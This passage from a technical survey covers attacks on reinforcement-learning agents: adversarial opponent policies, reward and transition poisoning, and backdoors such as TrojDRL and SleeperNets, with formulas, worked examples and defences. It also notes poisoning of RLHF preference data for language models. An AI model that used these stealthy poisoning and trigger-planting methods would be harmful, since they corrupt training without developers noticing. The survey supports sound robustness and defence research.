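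They then froze each of the two retrained runners and trained a new attacker against it. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had against the original victim. They also beat the original victim, so the retrained runners had kept some of its weaknesses.

The 10% figure was misleading because the formula for $T_\alpha$ contains $\pi_\nu$. Retraining the victim therefore changes the attacker's environment, and the old attacker had learned to act in the previous one, so a fair test of this defence needs an adaptive attack.

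The defence partly worked. The new attackers won by lying where the runner would trip over them, while the first ones had made the runner fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that more rounds of training against a growing and varied pool of attackers might remove the weaknesses that depend on confusing the victim.

### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure for how badly a policy can do against the opponent best suited to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for two-player zero-sum games. Let $v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's expected result. The attacker's best response $b(\pi_\nu)$ is the policy that makes this result as low as possible. The game value $v^*$ is the result the victim could guarantee itself by playing optimally. The victim's shortfall is then

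$$\delta(\pi_\nu) = v^* - v(\pi_\nu, b(\pi_\nu))$$

and the exploitability of a pair of policies is the average of the two players' shortfalls. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the game value is 0. A player who chooses at random has a shortfall of 0. One who always plays rock has a shortfall of 1, because paper beats it every time.

An exact best response requires a search through the whole game, which is impossible for Go or for robots with continuous movements. A trained attacker $\pi_\alpha$ gives a lower bound instead:

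$$v^* - v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \le \delta(\pi_\nu)$$

Sumo is symmetric, so its game value is zero. The victim that fell in 88% of games scored at most 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, which is at least 0.76 below that value. You Shall Not Pass isn't symmetric, and nobody knows how often a perfect runner beats a perfect blocker. The rise from 47% to 86% shows that the blocker could gain 39 percentage points by changing its policy, so the self-play pair was not in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. But the rise could also mean that the normal blocker was weak. The masked victim is better evidence of a flaw in the runner, since it shows that the runner responded badly to this attacker, although it doesn't show that any single policy would do well against every blocker.

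Testing an agent against ordinary opponents can greatly underestimate how exploitable it is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a small card game, and matched it against a near-optimal player, which won only 30% of what a best response would have won. An optimal policy is safe against any opponent, but it isn't designed to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the optimal policy is to play at random, which only draws on average against someone who always plays rock.

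The bound can be far below the true value. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a chess program they had modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. The attacker learned to beat an early version of the program but not later ones. They think it never won a game against the later versions by chance and so had no rewards to learn from. But the program couldn't beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so there was almost certainly a way to win that the training missed.

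Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player with one losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how much training an attacker needed. The attacker always eventually succeeded against their Go program, but it took longer when the program searched further ahead. That success is open to dispute because the attacker exploited how the software counted stones at the end of the game. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the program the win.

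### What makes an opponent adversarial

Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, list three properties that people associate with an adversary. It may be effective at making the victim fail, subtle enough to escape notice, or specific to one victim. Adversarial examples in image classification usually have all three. The attacker in You Shall Not Pass was effective, and it was specific in that the masked victim beat it easily, but it was not subtle because it lay in a heap on the ground.

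Casper and colleagues require only that an adversary be effective. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a system can be made to fail. But it also counts any sufficiently good player as an adversary, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the victim has a flaw or has just met a better opponent.

This matters for newer attacks with higher success rates. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write the attacker's reward functions. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote four reward functions, a separate attacker trained on each, and GPT-4o used the best result to write the next set. The researchers then trained the attacker further, with extra reward for influencing the victim in states where a wrong move would harm the victim most. Their method had the following success rates in three of the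 same games.

| Game | Win-or-lose reward, as in 2019 | Rewards written by GPT-4o | With extra training on critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |

The final reward for Sumo included points for standing upright, controlling the ring and destabilising the opponent. Those are also the skills of a good wrestler, so some of the gain may come from better play rather than from exploiting weaknesses specific to the victim.

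The first column shows how much such figures depend on the setup. Jiang and colleagues got 51% in You Shall Not Pass with the 2019 method, while Gleave and colleagues had reported 86%. The new method's 85% is higher than the 51% but not the 86%.

### Reading the victim's activations

The 2019 attacker saw the game but nothing inside the victim. Casper and colleagues let their attacker also receive, at every step, the probabilities the victim assigned to its possible actions, the victim's estimate of its future reward, the activations of its network's last layer, or all of these. The action probabilities help the attacker predict what the victim will do next. The reward estimate helps the attacker judge its own position, because in a zero-sum game its expected reward is roughly the negative of the victim's.

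They trained 20 victims to play a simulated football game in which each player controls a team of 11, then trained attackers against each victim for 50 million steps. All the white-box attackers did better on average than the black-box ones. Those given the victim's activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million.

In principle, this access gives the attacker no new information, because the victim computes its activations from the state of the game, which the attacker can also observe. A black-box attacker with unlimited training could learn the same responses, but an attacker with access learns them faster. The black-box attackers were still behind those with access after 50 million steps, the same number used to train the victims, and a tester who stopped there would have underestimated how exploitable the victims were.

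Casper and colleagues expect the method to help defenders more than attackers, because developers have full access to their own systems and most attackers don't. They also argue that outside auditors may need the same access. However, when they trained a simulated running robot to withstand disturbances, using white-box attackers made it no more robust than using black-box attackers.

### Partial control of the opponent

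An attacker who hijacks another agent may not control it all the time. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, turn the degree of control into a budget. At each step the hijacked agent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$:

$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha$$

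With $\epsilon = 1$ this is the 2019 threat model. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the attack can change the victim's expected return by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In theory, an attacker with very little control can do only limited damage. The limit is loose for long games, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it equals $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. Since no return can exceed 100, the limit is uninformative once the attacker controls more than 0.5% of the steps.

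Partial control can also make an attack harder to notice. In a wrestling game between simulated robots, Liu and colleagues compared two attackers that won equally often, one with 20% control and one with full control. The victim's observations were much closer to normal play under the partial attack. They measured this closeness as a distance between distributions, so it is unclear how often a working detector would miss the attack.

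Liu and colleagues' defence trains attacker and victim together to find the victim policy with the best worst-case return for a given $\epsilon$. If the two learn at the same speed, they can cycle through strategies without settling, as when one player of rock-paper-scissors switches to paper, the other to scissors, and the first to rock. Liu and colleagues therefore let the attacker learn much faster than the victim. The attacker then stays close to a best response, so each small update improves the victim against nearly the worst attack that $\epsilon$ allows. They prove that the victim's worst-case performance, averaged over training, approaches the best possible. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities for every state and doesn't extend to neural networks.

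For the wrestling robots, which do use neural networks, they froze the trained victim and trained a new attacker against it, the same test that had revealed the earlier defence's weakness. The new attacker did worse against this victim than against victims trained by self-play or with equal learning speeds. This is good evidence that the method is better than those alternatives, but a stronger attacker could still find a larger weakness.

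### Attackers outside the victim's task

In a zero-sum game, an attacker that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's. In other games these are separate goals, and the attacker has to choose between them. One approach rewards the attacker for its own gain minus the victim's. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) builds on this work by training a second network to imitate the victim while the attacker learns. The two networks are hard to train together because the imitator learns from games that change whenever the attacker's policy does.

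Exploitability also becomes less informative here. *ApproxED* (2023) describes it as how much players can benefit by changing only their own strategy. An attacker willing to sacrifice its own reward to hurt the victim could do great harm without benefiting from the change.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers that are bystanders rather than opponents and take no part in the victim's task. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the victims fought computer-controlled enemies while the attackers moved around the same map as neutral units. In a driving simulator, the attackers were other cars on the road.

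These attackers don't know the victims' rewards, see only part of the environment, and learn whether the victims succeeded only when the episode ends. Peng and colleagues therefore reward them for causing failure, for example by exposing victims to damage or delaying their task. A recurrent network $M$ estimates this reward at each step from the attackers' partial observations $o_t$. It learns by reducing

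$$\Big(R_{\text{end}} - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

where $R_{\text{end}}$ is the reward computed from the final outcome. In this way the network learns to spread the result of an episode over the steps that led to it.

| Task | Victims' success without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
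| StarCraft, eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The StarCraft victims had trained alongside neutral units that moved at random, so the mere presence of these units wasn't new to them. But these results don't show whether the victims failed because they were confused or because they were obstructed. In the highway test, three of the eight cars were attackers, enough to block or hit a driver who made no mistakes. Gleave and colleagues had kept to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving.

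Retraining the victims again helped against attacks, but it made them much worse when nobody was attacking. On one StarCraft map, their win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without one. Peng and colleagues also tried two published defences in the fight between single marines: CAMP, which protects against altered observations, and PATROL, which trains the victim against opponents in two-player zero-sum games.

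| Defence | Victim's win rate under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| CAMP | 6% |
| PATROL, known attacker | 82% |
| PATROL, retrained attackers | 38% |

CAMP's failure is unsurprising, because the neutral marine really is where the victim sees it. PATROL looked effective until the attackers retrained. Peng and colleagues also changed the number of attackers in that test, so the drop from 82% to 38% can't be attributed to retraining alone.

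## Corrupting rewards and transitions during training (from 2019)

A poisoning attacker needs to act only during training, because the damage stays in the policy, whereas an adversarial opponent has to be in the game each time it wants the victim to fail. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) showed how an attacker can make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice by changing only the rewards in the training data.

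An untargeted attacker succeeds if the victim learns any policy that earns much less than it should have. A targeted attacker wants the victim to learn one particular policy, and succeeds if the victim takes the actions the attacker chose, regardless of how this affects the victim's return. For example, a targeted attack might teach a delivery robot to drive past a certain shop without making it any slower.

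Besides rewards, a poisoner may corrupt the transitions or replace the agent's actions before they reach the environment. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) extends poisoning to the human preference data used to train language models.

### The cheapest change that teaches a policy

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, treat a targeted attack as an optimisation problem. Their attacker knows the true rewards $R$ and transitions but not the victim's learning algorithm. Let $\rho(\pi, R)$ be the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns, and let $\pi^\dagger$ be the target policy. The attacker looks for altered rewards $\hat R$ that solve

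$$\min_{\hat R}\ \|\hat R - R\|_p \quad \text{with} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger, \hat R) \ge \rho(\pi, \hat R) + \epsilon \ \text{ for every other policy } \pi$$

The margin $\epsilon$ makes the target policy strictly better than every other policy, so the learner has no tie to break. An attacker who alters transitions solves the same problem with the transition probabilities as the unknowns.

With two actions and 100 states there are about $10^{30}$ other policies to beat. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to beat those that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are 100. Let $\pi^\dagger_{s \to a}$ be the policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target, and let $\mu(s)$ be the share of steps it spends in $s$. Then

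$$\chi(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\rho(\pi^\dagger_{s \to a}, R) - \rho(\pi^\dagger, R) + \epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right)$$

is the amount by which the attacker must lower the reward for $a$ in $s$ if it leaves the target policy's own rewards alone. The division by $\mu(s)$ means that a rare state needs a larger change, since each visit adds little to the average.

At the invented crossing, suppose the attacker wants the victim to go every time, with a margin of 0.01. The policy that looks first averages 0.95 and the target policy 0.45, and they differ only in the 5% of cases when a car is present, so

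$$\chi = \frac{0.95 - 0.45 + 0.01}{0.05} = 10.2$$

The attacker can close this gap by raising the reward for going in front of a car from −10 to 0.2, just above the 0 for waiting. If the victim goes at every crossing, the attacker changes the reward by 10.2 at 5% of them, an average of 0.51 per crossing.

To teach the victim always to wait, the attacker has to lower the reward for going at a clear crossing from 1 to about −0.01. This change is a tenth the size of the one needed to teach "always go", but it applies to 95% of crossings, so the average corruption is 0.96 for the same victim. "Always go" therefore requires less total corruption, while "always wait" requires a smaller maximum change to any single reward.

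An attacker who wants to keep the largest change small can split one change into two. Raising the reward for going in front of a car by 5.1 and lowering the reward for waiting there by 5.1 has the same effect on the victim as a single change of 10.2. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lower bound that is exactly 5.1 here, so no reward attack with this margin can keep every change below 5.1.

### Editing a dataset and poisoning a live learner

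The victim in Ma and colleagues' attack estimates the rewards and transitions from a fixed dataset, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can see the whole dataset and knows how the victim makes its estimates.

In their smallest example, an agent in one of two states can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for a reward of 0. The dataset has four records, one for each action in each state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the attacker wants the agent always to move, with the Q-value of moving at least 1 higher than that of staying. The smallest edit by Euclidean distance swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. This changes four rewards by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{4} = 2$.

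Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can teach any target policy this way if the learner keeps a table of states and actions and the data include every pair at least once. They also bound the cost. Let $\Delta$ be the most by which the target action falls short of the best rival in any state, plus the margin. For $T$ records, with at least $n$ for each pair,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\, n^{1/p} \ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\, T^{1/p}$$

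In the example, $\Delta$ is 2 and the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The bounds are far apart, but the attacker can compute them from the clean data before planning the attack. The attacker has less freedom against a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller whose actions are a linear function of the state. In that case, the attacker can teach only linear policies that would be optimal for some quadratic cost.

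When an attacker poisons an agent that is still learning, each altered reward adds to the total amount of tampering. If the attacker alters the rewards for target actions, the tampering never ends, because a victim that has learned the target policy keeps taking those actions. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore let the attacker alter rewards only for actions that differ from the target policy.

That changes how much each attack must alter the rewards in the crossing example. An attacker teaching "always wait" changes the reward by about 1 whenever the victim goes at a clear crossing, but the victim soon stops going, and the average change falls from 0.96 towards zero. An attacker teaching "always go" by raising the reward for going in front of a car must make an average change of 0.51 per crossing for as long as training lasts. Lowering the reward for waiting when a car is coming from 0 to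 −10.2 works better, because the attacker doesn't have to change any rewards once the victim has learned to go.

Rakhsha and colleagues observed both patterns in a simulation with four states. When the attacker did not alter the target actions, the learner adopted the target policy and the average cost fell. When the attacker used the lowest-cost edits for a fixed environment, the total cost grew in proportion to time.

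This attack needs little corruption when the learner is efficient. Regret is the total reward a learner loses over training, compared with the best policy. Efficient algorithms keep it to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, so they rarely depart from whatever policy looks best. Once the attacker has made the target policy look best, it needs to intervene only when the learner departs from that policy, which happens about 1,000 times in a million episodes, ignoring constants.

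### When the attack is impossible

The result that reward changes can teach any policy assumes that a reward can take any value. Transition changes aren't guaranteed to be able to teach every policy. If every state and action earns nearly the same reward, sending the victim to different states can't make one policy clearly better than another. In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulation, reward attacks required larger changes as the margin grew, while transition attacks became impossible above a margin of 0.85.

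Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied attacks in which rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Their attacker may interfere only when the victim departs from the target policy, by falsifying the reward, secretly replacing the action, or both. They prove that neither method alone is always enough to make the victim learn the target policy.

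In an invented example, an agent chooses left or right and then collects a fixed reward in the room it enters. Going left gives a reward of 0.1, and the room there gives another 0.1. Going right gives 0.5, and the room there gives 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to choose left but can't change the rewards in the rooms, because the agent has no choice there and so never departs from the target policy.

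| What the attacker does when the agent chooses right | Total for left | Total for right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Reports a reward of 0 for the choice | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sends the agent left instead | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sends the agent left and reports a reward of 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Lowering the reward isn't enough because the better room still makes up for it, and replacing the action only produces a tie. Doing both works, and Rangi and colleagues prove that it does in general. The attack needs total corruption of about $\sqrt{T}$ against any efficient learner, even if the attacker knows nothing about the environment. The impossibility depends on the attacker's restriction, however. In this example, an attacker who could also lower the reward in the right-hand room would succeed by changing rewards alone.

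*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that separates vulnerable from robust environments when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The test is whether bounded rewards exist that put the target policy ahead by a positive margin without changing any reward along that policy's path. If they do, an attacker can impose the target policy on any learner with low regret, using an average amount of corruption per episode that shrinks towards zero. If they don't, at least one standard algorithm resists every attack that uses so little corruption, even though it has no built-in defence.

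Real control tasks are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues learned linear approximations of three simulated tasks. When the test classed an approximation as vulnerable, the attacker reached its goal in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When the test classed one as robust, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The approximations varied between training runs, and the same task could fall into either class. As the researchers acknowledge, a "robust" result therefore applies to one learned approximation and does not guarantee that the original task is robust.

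*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker that can influence the victim only through another agent's behavior. It proves that even deciding whether the attacker can impose a given policy is computationally intractable in general.

### Watching the learner

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker see the victim's table of Q-values and choose each corruption accordingly. They call this attack adaptive because it responds to the victim's progress, not because it is designed to defeat a defence.

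The budget is a cap $\Delta$ on the change to any one reward. Let $g$ be the most by which a target action's true Q-value falls short of the best action's. The attack is bound to fail if

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

and some attack succeeds if

$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

At the crossing each episode has one reward, so $\gamma$ has no effect and the two thresholds are equal. The threshold is 0.5 for "always wait", where $g$ is 1, and 5 for "always go", where $g$ is 10. An attacker who can shift rewards by 2 can therefore teach the victim to wait at clear crossings but can't teach it to drive into cars. In longer tasks the upper threshold is higher than the lower one, by a factor of 19 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so for many budgets these two results don't determine whether the attack can succeed.

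In the attack used to prove the upper threshold, the attacker doesn't monitor the learner but replaces the rewards with a fixed false set and waits for the learner to explore. This can be slow, because a learner that explores at random may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to try everything.

The adaptive attacker speeds this up by controlling individual Q-learning updates. With learning rate $\alpha$, adding $\delta$ to a reward shifts the updated Q-value by $\alpha\delta$. The attacker picks $\delta$ to put the new value just above or just below those of the other actions. It starts with the target state farthest from the victim's starting point, uses false rewards to lead the victim there, and makes the victim prefer the target action in that state. It then moves on to nearer states without disturbing the ones it has finished.

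Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. The proof assumes a high cap on corruption, because with a learning rate of 0.1, for example, changing a Q-value by 1 takes a corruption of 10. It also assumes the attacker cares about only a few states, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of those states.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on learned control of wireless networks, describes a simpler kind of adaptive attack. The attacker waits until the victim's recent rewards are high, then reverses their sign or shrinks them.

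### Attacks on deep reinforcement learning

Most of these proofs concern small tables of states or linear models. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tests attacks on neural-network agents by an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. The attacker has an untargeted goal and sees each state, action and reward during training, but has too little memory or computing power to learn from them.

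Both main attacks begin with a randomly generated policy. The action-evasion attack penalises the agent whenever it does roughly what the random policy would do. In a maze, this amounts to forbidding one random direction at every junction, and if one of those directions is the only way out, the agent never learns to leave. In an open space the agent could walk around the forbidden moves, so the action-inducing attack instead penalises everything except the random policy's actions. Both attacks need few interventions because the agent soon avoids whatever they penalise.

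One test trained the one-legged Hopper robot for 600,000 steps with the algorithms TD3 and SAC. The attacker could change a reward by 25, up to a total of 2,500 per episode. Hopper's rewards vary by only about 4 per step on average. A baseline attacker applied the same change at random moments. Without an attack, the TD3 agent's return was 3,502.

| Share of steps the attacker could alter | Random moments | Action evasion | Action inducing |
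|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

Altering 1% of the steps ruined the TD3 agent's performance. The SAC agent, which earned 3,496 without an attack, earned 2,220 under action evasion at 1% but only 55 at 2%. These are averages over ten runs, which sometimes varied widely. That may be why the action-inducing attack appears weaker at 2% than at 1%. The attacks failed in a few cases, such as a lunar-landing task with one variant of DQN.

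Similar attacks target neural-network agents that learn from fixed datasets. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes one, the Policy Contrast Attack, which rewrites the rewards so that good behaviour in the data looks poor and poor behaviour looks good.

### Measuring the damage

The return during training doesn't reliably show whether poisoning worked, because the attacker has falsified the rewards. At the crossing, a victim that has learned always to go receives 1 when the road is clear and the false 0.2 when a car is coming, so it averages 0.96. A developer watching the training curve would think it slightly better than a healthy agent, which averages 0.95. In a clean environment, the same policy averages 0.45.

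Xu and colleagues therefore scored policies by their true rewards. They tested the agent after each stage of training and reported its best policy. This favours the victim, since a developer who sees only false rewards couldn't identify that policy. The fall from 3,502 to 159 thus means that the agent never learned to hop well.

An agent that keeps learning after deployment has no final policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues measured the share of steps on which such an agent departed from the target policy. This measure suits a targeted attack, but it doesn't show how soon the agent would recover once the rewards were no longer corrupted.

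### Defences and their budgets

One defence is to design the rewards well. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner eventually finds the correct policy if the attacker's cap is below

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{(smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values)}$$

so they recommend rewards that separate good actions clearly from bad ones. This assumes that the attacker can change each reward only slightly, though it may change every one of them. Multiplying all rewards by ten widens the gaps, but it helps only if the attacker's cap doesn't grow with them.

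Another defence changes the learning algorithm so that its loss depends on how much the attacker corrupts. Rangi and colleagues cite BARBAR-RL, an algorithm from 2021, whose regret is of the order of

$$\sqrt{T} + C^2$$

where $C$ is the total corruption of rewards and transitions. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the learner's action before it interferes. With no attack, $C$ is 0 and the regret grows at the same rate as for an ordinary efficient learner, so the protection costs little when nobody attacks, constants aside.

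For a million episodes and a total corruption of 100, $C^2$ is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. At a total corruption of 1,000, $C^2$ equals the number of episodes, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The combined reward-and-action attack also needs a total corruption of roughly 1,000, so there is little room to reduce the corruption the attack needs or increase the amount the defence tolerates.

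The attacks on Hopper are far outside this range. An attacker who alters 6,000 rewards by 25 each corrupts the rewards by a total of 150,000, while the square root of 600,000 steps is about 775. Xu and colleagues add that guarantees of this kind cover finite tables of states and don't carry over to deep reinforcement learning. They mention one algorithm from 2021 that has a guarantee under strong assumptions, including a linear value function. Its designers also tested it on neural networks, against an attack that reversed the sign of the reward. When Xu and colleagues tried sign reversal on the TD3 Hopper agent, at 1% of the steps and with no cap on the size of each change, the return fell only to 3,157. Action evasion, with a cap, had cut it to 159. Surviving sign reversal is therefore weak evidence that a learner is robust.

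For a fixed dataset, a defender can obtain a certificate by assigning each record to exactly one of several subsets, training a policy on each subset, and letting the policies vote on every action. An altered record can change only one vote, however large the alteration, so the winning margin shows how many records an attacker can alter without changing the chosen action. This defense assumes that the attacker can alter only a limited number of records.

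Suppose the defender has 1,000 records of the crossing, each showing what both actions would have earned, and splits them into 50 subsets of 20. About 18 subsets will contain no car. If the policies trained on those subsets always go, the vote when a car appears is 32 to 18 for waiting. If an attacker alters six records, waiting still wins by at least 26 to 24.

Whether this is better than ordinary training depends on how large the false rewards can be. An ordinary learner averages the rewards in all 1,000 records, about 50 of which involve a car. If false rewards can be any size, one record showing a reward of 500 is enough to make this learner go, and the vote is much safer. If false rewards must stay between −10 and 1, the attacker has to alter 46 of the 50 records to mislead the ordinary learner, but altering eight can be enough to swing the vote, because many subsets contain only one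 record with a car.

Splitting also hurts performance when nobody attacks. With 200 subsets of five records, about 155 would contain no car, so the majority would vote to drive into one. In a task with many decisions, one overturned vote can lead the agent into states where the policies disagree more, so a certificate for the return has to cover every state the attacker could steer the agent to.

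## Planting a backdoor during training (from 2019)

A backdoored policy misbehaves only when the attacker's trigger appears, so it does well in a clean environment, where careful testing can reveal ordinary reward poisoning. Researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers by training them on pictures with a small added mark. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) published what they believed was the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning.

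### Two aims and two measurements

The attacker wants the victim to take a chosen target action $a^+$ whenever the trigger is present, and to perform as well as a normal agent when it is absent. Let $\delta(s)$ be state $s$ with the trigger added, $\pi^+$ the backdoored policy, and $\pi$ a policy trained in the same way without tampering. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the two aims as

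$$\text{attack success:}\ \max\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big] \qquad \text{stealth:}\ \min\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

where $V_\pi(s)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ in the clean task.

Either measurement can be misleading on its own. In the hypothetical crossing example, suppose the trigger is a sticker on a road sign and the target action is to go.

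| Agent | Goes when the sticker is present | Return without the sticker | Return with the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, looks first | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reckless, always goes | 100% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Backdoored | 100% | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The reckless agent has a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor, and the normal agent scores 95% because most crossings are clear. Clean return alone doesn't reveal the backdoor either, since the normal and backdoored agents both earn 0.95. A tester would get a much clearer result by showing the sticker only when a car is coming, because the normal agent then never goes and the backdoored one always does.

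Kiourti and colleagues also require that the trigger have little effect on a normally trained agent. Otherwise, the attacker may only have found a pattern that would confuse the network even without a backdoor, as in the observation attacks of 2017.

### TrojDRL

The trigger in TrojDRL is a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the top left corner of an Atari frame. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps the patch on an observation and replaces the reward for that step with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise.

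The penalty matters because the victim was an actor-critic agent, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state. It reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in that state. Ignoring later rewards, if every action in a stamped frame earned +1, the frame would have a value of 1 and every action would have an advantage of 0. With +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, an agent that picks the target action half the time averages 0, so the target action has an advantage of 1.

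Kiourti and colleagues tested two levels of access. A strong attacker runs the training for the victim, as a cloud provider might, and can replace the agent's actions. It forces the target action on half of the frames stamped with the trigger and a different action on the rest, so that the agent experiences both rewards. A weak attacker controls only the environment and must wait for the agent to try the target action itself. They also tested an untargeted attack, which substitutes a random action on each stamped frame and always gives a reward of +1, so that the trigger makes the agent act erratically.

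The targeted attacks worked with the patch stamped on 20,000 of 80 million training frames (0.025%). Across the games, the backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the patch. Untargeted attacks and smaller patches needed more poisoning.

To measure harm as well as obedience to the trigger, Kiourti and colleagues counted how many frames an agent survived in Breakout before losing a life. They started counting at a random moment and, in the triggered test, kept the patch on the screen from then on.

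| Agent | Frames survived with the patch | Frames survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack, strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted attack, weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Normal training | 723 | 613 |

The ball takes about 20 frames to return to the paddle, so a triggered agent typically missed it the next time it came down. The differences between the agents without the patch mean little because the standard deviations were between 364 and 549 frames.

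### Why a fixed reward can fail

TrojDRL gives the same reward in every state stamped with the trigger, whatever the task. Rathbun and colleagues use two small counterexamples to prove that no fixed reward works for every task.

In one of them, an agent can reach the finish by a fast route through one intermediate state or a slow route through two. The reward for finishing is 1. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, the trigger appears in a tenth of the intermediate states the agent visits, and the attacker gives a reward of 1 for taking the target action in the states where it appears.

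| Route | Value without poisoning | Value with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | $0.95^2$ = 0.903 | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.903 = 0.998 |
| Slow | $0.95^3$ = 0.857 | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.903 × 0.1 + 0.857 = 1.043 |

The poisoned agent learns to take the slow route because a longer trip gives it more chances to collect the attacker's reward. The attack is not stealthy, since the agent performs worse even when no trigger appears. For a poisoning rate $\beta$ and discount factor $\gamma$, this happens whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. Changing the size of the attacker's reward doesn't help, because the counterexample sets the reward for finishing equal to it.

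In the other counterexample, the agent avoids the target action. Doing so brings a single fixed penalty but leads to a state that gives reward repeatedly. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, those later rewards outweigh anything the attacker offered.

The proof shows that for any fixed reward and poisoning rate, the attack fails in at least one task. It doesn't show that the attack fails in most tasks. At a poisoning rate of 0.03%, the slow route becomes attractive only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9997.

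### The dynamic reward in SleeperNets

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose instead, adjusts the false reward to the agent's prospects in each state. When an agent takes action $a$ and moves to state $s'$, what counts for its learning is the reward plus the discounted value of $s'$. The attacker wants this sum, in a triggered state, to be 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else, so it subtracts the future:

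$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it didn't. Adding $\gamma V(s')$ back leaves only this term. The value of a triggered state $s_p$ is therefore the probability that the agent takes the target action there:

$$V(s_p) = \pi(a^+ \mid s_p)$$

No later reward can tempt the agent away from the target action, because later rewards have dropped out of the sum.

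The attacker must also stop the agent from seeking out or avoiding triggered states. It does this by correcting the reward one step earlier. If the agent would have moved to $s'$ but the attacker shows it the triggered version $\delta(s')$, the reward for that move becomes

$$r' = R - \gamma V(\delta(s')) + \gamma V(s')$$

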